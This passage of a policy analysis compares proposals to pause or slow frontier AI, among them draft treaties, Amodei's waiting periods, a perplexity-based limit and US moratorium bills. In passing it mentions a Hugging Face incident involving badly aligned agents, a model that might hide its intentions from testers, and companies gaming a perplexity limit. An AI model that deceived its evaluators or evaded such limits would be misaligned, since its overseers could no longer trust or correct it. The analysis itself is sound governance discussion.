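For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient general-purpose AI. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, few enough for governments to interview and track. Barnett warns that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Companies already use their models for some of this work, so this part of the plan looks weaker than it did in 2025.

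The draft also makes it hard to keep lowering the limit. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, an executive council would have to approve the new limit. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, and either could block the change. A country that had found a better algorithm would have a reason to block a lower limit.

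Scher and colleagues argue against delaying a pause because the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, and nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Barnett explains that stopping after training would be too late because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

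This is a serious problem for the Conditional Treaty, because its institutes might discover the danger only after the model exists. Inspections during training reduce the problem if the dangerous capability appears gradually enough for inspectors to catch it. The argument is also a problem for the halt agreement, which lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that they are not catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. If models like that count as catastrophically dangerous, controlling training is no longer enough, and states would also have to monitor the use of models.

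A false alarm would also do far more harm under Scher and colleagues' proposal. The Conditional Treaty would stop one model at a time, whereas they expect their halt could last for decades. They accept that it would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI, and that no government is ready to sign. Whether the halt is worthwhile depends mostly on the chance of disaster. They regard even a 10% risk of human extinction as unacceptable, but a reader who puts the risk at a small fraction of that could reasonably prefer a treaty that requires evidence before a model is stopped.

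### What would let training resume

PauseAI wants the pause to last until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. It would apply to models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or are expected by their developers to be more capable than GPT-4. An international agency would have to approve new training runs. If such systems cannot be made safe, PauseAI would never allow them. A technical breakthrough alone would not end the pause, because PauseAI also requires democratic control. However, it gives no test for when there is enough democratic control.

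Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for lifting the halt but leave the details open. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods will work on superintelligence. States would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. Because the executive council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force alone.

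*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a more definite procedure, though for a hypothetical US government project rather than a treaty. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but longer stops would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume training, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to a board of experts, which could refuse. A treaty could borrow this procedure because it specifies who must prove what, and to whom. Nobody can yet make a full safety case for much more advanced models, so a pause under this rule might be long.

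Unemployment is a minor topic in these drafts. Scholefield and colleagues exclude labour-market risks because the proposals they reviewed do not apply directly to those risks. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment as one of several other problems that a halt would help with, and hope that this will attract supporters who do not fear an AI takeover. They also argue that it is a reason for a long halt, because even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to prepare for mass unemployment and might require progress on it before ending the halt.

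Unemployment would not trigger the halt in these draft treaties, and they set no unemployment level at which it could end. Like any pause that covers only training, it would also do little for people already losing work to AI.

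## The 2026 proposals to slow the leading AI companies

While researchers were drafting treaties, the companies began asking for a coordinated slowdown. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, its heads of internal research and of policy. They argued for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause work on new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human help.

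Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause. According to Scientific American, the company gave little detail beyond suggesting that a pause could roughly follow the treaties covering medium-range nuclear missiles. Anthropic also said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Those conditions affect whether a pause would work, but they aren't triggers for starting or ending one.

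Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that a pause would be convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars, because the revenue would continue. Any pause that covers only development would have this effect, and would favour whichever company had the best model on sale at the time. This seems a good reason not to let a company choose the date of a pause, but a weak reason to reject the option altogether.

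OpenAI's position is that democratic processes, rather than individual laboratories, should set the pace of AI progress, as its employee Jason Wolfe summarised it in a statement quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's plan for outside testing is weaker than this suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in the plan cannot block a model's deployment. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on US aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Anthropic's plan arguably fits OpenAI's principle better than OpenAI's own plan does, because governments cannot decide the pace unless somebody is able to stop a model.

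In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The government could grant the request without slowing AI development. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly why so many people signed, since they did not have to agree on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that there had to be a plan for one.

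OpenAI's endorsement comes closest to a trigger. The company expects that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The indicator would be the rate of progress, but OpenAI gave no threshold. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the letter too mild. He wrote that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz endorsed the letter but also wanted a conditional pause, in which any laboratory that could not pass mandatory safety tests would have to stop frontier training until it could. His proposal has both a trigger and a release condition, and it does not depend on agreement from rivals.

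In September, state lawmakers called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. The name suggests that the parties would have to consent before any slowdown.

### A pledge that waits for other signatures

Employees could also slow the companies without waiting for managers or governments. The researchers' pledge proposed in May 2026 would take effect once N people at every frontier laboratory had signed, and the pause would last K months.

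A researcher who stops work alone risks their career and probably changes nothing, because colleagues carry on. The pledge removes that risk because it commits nobody to anything until N people have signed, and employers cannot punish signers whose names are still secret.

The pledge does not remove the temptation to let others make the sacrifice. Suppose a successful stop is worth *B* to a researcher and each participant loses *C* in pay and prospects, with *B* greater than *C*. If N − 1 colleagues at the researcher's laboratory have signed, and the other laboratories have reached their numbers, one more signature starts the pause and the researcher gains *B* − *C*. But if N colleagues have already signed, a researcher who stays out gets *B* without losing *C*. Many people would probably sign anyway, out of conviction or loyalty, but a selfish researcher would sign only if the pledge seemed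 likely to fall just short without their signature.

Signatures on the July letter give some idea of how hard it would be to reach N at every company. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. If N were 5% of staff, the signatories would have fallen short at OpenAI and Google, even though the letter asked nobody to stop work. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. The percentages may understate support among researchers, since well-known staff signed at a much higher rate, but a walkout by researchers becomes less effective as AI takes over more of their work.

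### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, roughly like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
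2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The steps need not happen strictly in order. As Amodei lists them, they have no end date and no trigger, because he thinks the danger is already close enough. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers spent the time on alignment.

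The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but objects to letting the industry set its own pace, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race. He argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way.

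Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join the company. If investors in the AI companies pay the evaluators well instead, their independence is still doubtful. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

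This is partly unfair to Amodei, who had asked governments to require the same access at other companies. The worry about pay and future jobs is harder to answer, and a legal requirement would not remove it. One of the groups Amodei had in mind, the non-profit METR, had no power to slow Anthropic's progress but has at least given the public new information about it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

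### From steps to legislation

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, goes some way towards meeting Karpf's objection, because it proposes a law. Amodei bases it on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and companies cannot refuse.
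3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei's suggestions include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

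States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The capability thresholds in the fifth principle would work like the companies' if-then commitments, except that a government could enforce them. But the release condition, "corresponding improvements", cannot yet be tested. Lifland would prefer to cap the computation that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than whether safety has kept up.

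### A pause that runs by the clock

The speed limit is much more definite. Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree, and companies have for years used AI in a mild form of it, to write code that filters data. The wait is meant to keep them away from the extreme form, in which a model might build its successor, and that model the next, with no human understanding what was happening.

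A waiting period lasts a fixed time and can begin without a failed test, an attack or job losses. This avoids the kind of argument that followed the Hugging Face incident, when outsiders and OpenAI disagreed about whether a threshold had been reached. Delaying a harmless model also does fairly little damage, because the delay blocks only one of its uses for two or three months. The weakness is that the period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. If testers found on day 59 of a 60-day period that a model was hiding its intentions, the company could still put it to work on day 61 unless the agency stepped in.

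The rule needs an indicator to determine which models have to wait. Under Amodei's wording, a company might release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them was significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would give an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait would start then and last perhaps 10 days at first, rising later to 90. Until it ended, the company could test the model for safety or train it further but not otherwise use it internally. An auditor could release a named model early to deal with an emergency.

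That version allows training to continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer model versions for testing. Developers would also accumulate better methods during the wait and use them all at once when training resumed.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because a fixed wait slows research more when progress is fast. If some measure of research ability doubles every year, a 60-day-old model is about 11% behind the newest. If the measure doubles every 30 days, the same model is 75% behind, and researchers who have to rely on it lose much more.

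Even so, the delay looks small. Lifland estimated how much a waiting period would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
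| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of figures come from modelling by the AI Futures Project or with its model, so neither is an independent check on the other. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and that they rest on a generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027.

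Gould and Bostock compare the 126-day delay, about a third of a year, with Amodei's hope of gaining an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting time, companies would have to wait nearly six months with each model to gain a year. They might have to wait longer, because each day of waiting produces less delay at 60 days than at 14. Amodei's proposal to let an agency extend the wait therefore matters more than the initial 60 to 90 days.

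### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, and Amodei said the wait might get longer. As worded, it would let the company sell a new model or use it for safety research on the first day. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the announcement came only weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

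Häggström, who thinks 14 days is far too short, calculated that if Anthropic can no longer control AI after six more generations of models, and each is delayed by 14 days, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. This should be an overestimate, because Häggström assumed that no progress happens during each delay. Gould and Bostock found a gain of 37 days, less than half as long.

Häggström's main complaint is moral. Amodei thinks companies should wait 60 to 90 days but, as Häggström reads him, will not do so without a guarantee that competitors will too. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei would reject the premise, because he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. But even on Amodei's view, 14 days is hard to defend as enough time for safety work, since he considers 60 to 90 days a suitable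 start for everyone. A 14-day wait makes more sense as a rehearsal. Lifland, who calls its effect "non-negligible", also values the practice it gives.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Lotz reported that the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the delay has a minimum length and a condition for ending it, which Anthropic itself judges.

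Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland used a model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers discover before then. Even so, the delay may well leave Anthropic with a better-protected model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't mind, though other news may have moved the price.

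Anthropic has taken a less noticed step that is closer to a conditional pause. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect attempts to use a model for harm. This delayed some launches, according to Constantin. Because the pause lasts until the inadequate safeguard improves, it cannot simply expire, though Anthropic presumably decides when the classifiers are good enough.

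### A limit on how well models predict

A week before Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a slowdown that would end when researchers reached a goal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models, and inform shared safety standards, by a measure called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after pretraining and before any later training. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), the logarithm of perplexity is

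*L* = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call *L* the pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37% every time, and 0.91 is equivalent to 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or roughly 50%.

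Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He does not set the level of the limits or define the milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that he also does not specify who would decide that developers had reached it. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 would be an obvious place to put a limit. The milestone might be, for example, a monitoring system that catches a set share of planted misbehaviour.

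The design would give developers a reason to do safety research quickly, because they could resume only after it had succeeded. A waiting period would not, since it would end at the same time whether or not they did the research. The drawback is that nobody knows how long the pause would last.

Developers might also reach the limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. The drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. However, OpenAI measured this on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

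A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

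Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to deal with. According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's concerns is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the pause finding better training methods.

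Companies could also cheat, for example with a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues use this as a crude example. Auditors would spot it easily, but they might struggle with subtler tricks, or with an honest change in how a company divides text into tokens.

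Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, and ideally would also limit the development of better training methods. A flawed number is at least harder to dispute than a company's written case that its model is safe, so the proposal seems right for a first agreement, provided that the "other measurements" include tests of finished models. Altman has said he hopes the field will agree on common limits.

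### Amodei's condition about China

Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In early December, he said a pause would have to be global and verified. Anthropic had set a similar condition in June for the leading laboratories, but Amodei's also requires China's agreement. It also makes verification part of the trigger, so a promise from China would not be enough to start the pause.

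A waiting period or a perplexity limit would be harder to verify than the missile agreements Anthropic cited. Inspectors can count missiles, but a waiting period restricts what a company does with a model inside its own offices, and a perplexity limit applies to a number the company calculates itself. Pauses that inspectors could check by monitoring chips, like the halt in the Berkeley researchers' draft treaty, would be easier to verify abroad.

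Lifland agrees with Amodei that China matters, but Amodei would require agreement before a pause began, while Lifland would pause first and set a condition for ending it. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, as slowly as it could without falling behind.

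The better order depends largely on whether a unilateral pause would make China more willing to agree, and neither side has much evidence on that. The size of the US lead also matters. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a pause of several years without China would give up the lead. But the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would be shorter than that lead. So competition with China is a much better argument against a long unilateral pause than against making every American company wait 60 days.

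## The US bill to stop data centre construction until workers are protected

Unlike Amodei, Senator Bernie Sanders would start a halt without waiting for China. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the US Senate on 25 March, would stop construction of AI data centres the day it became law. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced the bill with him and introduced a House version in June. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws to protect workers, among other things.

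The bill would halt construction first and make protection against job loss one of the conditions for ending the halt. An unemployment trigger would instead let construction continue until joblessness reached some level. No unemployment figure starts or ends the bill's moratorium.

The bill justifies the halt with forecasts. It lists ten warnings, predictions and plans from scientists and business leaders, six of which concern AI or robots replacing workers. One is Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The sponsors therefore don't have to prove that AI has already replaced any workers, but people who doubt the forecasts will see little reason for the labour part of the bill.

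### Which data centres, and what stops

The bill covers connected buildings and equipment under common ownership that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Twenty megawatts would power around 14,000 H100 chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

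The 20-megawatt test doesn't mention AI, so it could cover a large data centre built for weather forecasting. This also makes the law harder to evade, because a company couldn't avoid it by describing a new data centre as ordinary cloud storage.

No construction or upgrading could begin or "proceed" at any of these sites, so builders would have to leave half-finished centres as they were. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could get around the ban on construction by filling an old building with faster chips. But the bill does not define upgrading either, so it is unclear whether replacing a broken chip with a newer model would count. Existing centres could keep training and running models.

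The energy secretary could enforce compliance through subpoenas, inspections and the refusal of future permits, but the bill sets no fine or prison sentence for building during the pause. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each centre's energy and water use, wages and jobs created, but not on how many jobs AI had displaced elsewhere.

### What would end the moratorium

Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

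- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics;
- new data centres do not raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- communities can reject a data centre that would affect them.

The condition about workers requires "putting policies in place to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" and requires the companies to share their wealth with the public. Given the word "prevent", unemployment benefits or a basic income would not seem to be enough, although they might count as sharing wealth. A law forbidding employers to dismiss staff and give their work to AI would clearly satisfy the requirement on displacement. Grants for retraining might satisfy it too, since the policies must be intended to prevent displacement but do not have to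 succeed. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, repeats the condition without adding detail.

The new laws must also expressly end the moratorium, which prevents a company from arguing in court that several existing laws together meet the conditions. In practice, only the express ending matters legally, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could lift the moratorium in a single sentence without protecting any workers, so the list of protections is closer to a negotiating position than to a binding test.

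The bill would end the halt once Congress passed a law to protect workers, which is much easier to verify than whether workers are protected. Measuring protection would require agreement on how many jobs AI had eliminated and how many losses were acceptable. However, the bill's condition is not tied to what happens to workers. If Congress passed a weak law, building would resume even as people went on losing their jobs, and nothing in the bill would restart the halt. The halt would also continue during full employment if Congress passed no law.

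Under the moratorium, a dispute over one item in the list could keep construction stopped across the country. In September, a single Democratic senator blocked a House-passed bill on one of those items, the effect of data centres on energy costs, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. The senator thought the bill did not go far enough.

Sanders could reply that, under a moratorium, companies would have to lobby for the laws that could end it. At present they have little reason to want such laws, because they can build while Congress does nothing. This is probably the best argument for putting the halt first, but a moratorium would also give anyone who wanted a permanent ban on data centres a reason to block those laws. Companies that already owned large data centres might not lobby very hard, since the halt would stop newer rivals from catching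 up.

A different release condition would allow building to resume one project at a time. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator, wants a moratorium in Georgia that would exempt any project that doesn't raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution or depend on secret deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A developer could meet those conditions without waiting for Congress. Job loss would be hard to treat this way, because nobody can tell in advance which jobs a given data centre will eliminate.

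### From construction to AI progress

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a February speech to the Senate, Sanders (2026) said four companies were spending about $670 billion on data centres in 2026. He also expected that training the most advanced models would soon take 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, such a run would take about four months on 100,000 H100s, the most Barnett thinks a frontier model may need. A company that already had that many chips in one place could go ahead despite the moratorium. The bill would delay training runs too large for existing sites, and companies that don't yet have a large site.

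The effect would build up slowly, starting when a half-built centre failed to open on time, perhaps within months. If a company's computing capacity had been doubling every year, it would have 84% of the capacity it had expected after three months of the moratorium, half after one year and a quarter after two. A ban that let builders finish the sites they had already started would take longer to have any effect.

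Better algorithms would make up for some of the loss. Suppose the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, the slow end of Barnett's range. Before the moratorium, doubling the chips and tripling the efficiency of the algorithms would have multiplied the company's effective computing power by 6 each year. Afterwards, the algorithms alone would multiply it by 3. Measured in doublings per year, progress would continue at about 61% of its former speed. The slowdown would be greater if algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs, and smaller if companies moved chips from serving customers to training.

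The moratorium would affect current jobs more directly than a halt to training, because it would limit how many copies of existing models could run at once. But it might protect fewer workers than it seems to. If computing became scarce, companies would sell it to the highest bidder, and an employer replacing well-paid staff can pay more than someone using a chatbot at home. Construction workers would lose work immediately.

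Foreign data centres could keep operating, and American companies could rent them. To limit this, the bill would ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. The United States does not have those laws, and probably no other country has all of them, so at first the ban would apply to nearly the whole world. A country could regain access by passing comparable laws, but the export ban would not end when the American moratorium did. China could still build data centres with its own chips.

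### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Sanders called for an immediate pause in the development of increasingly powerful AI itself, in the United States and abroad, and his announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unlike his call for a global pause, the bill that followed sets a condition for ending the pause, but it covers only the United States.

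Sanders wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who has separately proposed an AI tax linked to unemployment. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

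| | Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | The bill becoming law | The bill becoming law |
| What stops | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more |
| What ends the halt | New laws, including one that expressly ends it | A staffed department with rules for advanced AI |
| Who can end it | Congress | The new department |
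| Condition about jobs | Policies to prevent displacement by AI | None |

The department's release condition is easier to meet than the moratorium's because it doesn't require Congress to agree a second time, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the department. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by appointing people to write lenient rules quickly. The condition also doesn't require any evidence that advanced AI has become safer. The department would assess safety later, when it reviewed each company's plans before development and decided whether to approve the finished model for public use.

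The permanent ban raises a bigger problem because, read literally, its definition of superintelligence could cover models already on sale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current language models can already deceive humans to some extent, so the department would need to set a threshold for deception.

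The penalties are far harsher than those in the moratorium bill. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders has urged President Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits. A global pause would need its own condition for ending, because a US department could finish its rules when other countries had barely begun, and each government would want to know whether it could restart when the United States did.

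### Critics and the sponsors' reply

Some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that companies in other industries don't set safety rules based on their own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the worry that Chinese companies would carry on. The moratorium bill has a similar weakness. It cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis as supporters of a slowdown, but both said they would support one only if other countries slowed down too, and the bill doesn't include that condition.

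In his February speech, Sanders gave a more direct answer on China. He argued that nobody should want to win a race to eliminate millions of jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. This argument is persuasive if the AI would be disastrous no matter who built it. But people who think careful developers can make AI safe will still want those developers to build it first.

Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to rising electricity bills. He would make developers pay for the extra power generation and transmission they need. This seems clearly better than a halt as a response to electricity bills, but it would not address job loss or dangerous models, the sponsors' other reasons for stopping construction. Sanders says the moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs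 the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach than their ban.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has come close to passing. The Senate's moratorium bill went to the Commerce Committee in March, and the House version went to two committees in June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an online record of the House bill, showed no further action by August. The superintelligence bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar published it on 23 September. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

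The November elections improved the sponsors' chances by giving Democrats control of both chambers. On 17 November, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also called for a moratorium on data centres. But the current bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centres, could veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

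Supporters of a moratorium may also disagree about when it should end. At the November event, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy prices, the strain on the grid and pollution. Hawley has campaigned against passing the cost of data centres on to households. If most of the votes come from people with these concerns, the sponsors may have to drop the job displacement condition to pass the bill.

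## US bills that act when unemployment rises

Three Democrats have proposed rules that would take effect when economic figures worsen, whereas Sanders would stop construction before AI has cost many people their jobs. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wants a response from the whole federal government if unemployment passes 5.5%. Greg Casar, who wrote the superintelligence ban with Sanders, wants a tax on AI companies that rises with unemployment. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, wants to send people money when economic signals suggest that AI is displacing workers.

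These triggers release money or government action. They do not halt AI development, and companies could keep training new models however high unemployment rose.

| | Schatz | Casar | Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Unemployment rate | U-4, a slightly broader unemployment rate | Labour force participation, wages, or productivity compared with job growth |
| Threshold | Above 5.5% | Tax rate rises once U-4 passes 5% | "Sustained" or "rapid" change |
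| Duration | Two quarters | Tax charged yearly | Unclear |
| Action | Agencies give priority to employment | Higher tax to fund public jobs | Payments to the public, training and AI oversight |
| Release condition | None given | Tax rate falls as U-4 falls | Presumably when the signals fade |
| Status | Planned | In committee | Campaign plan |

### Schatz's 5.5% rule

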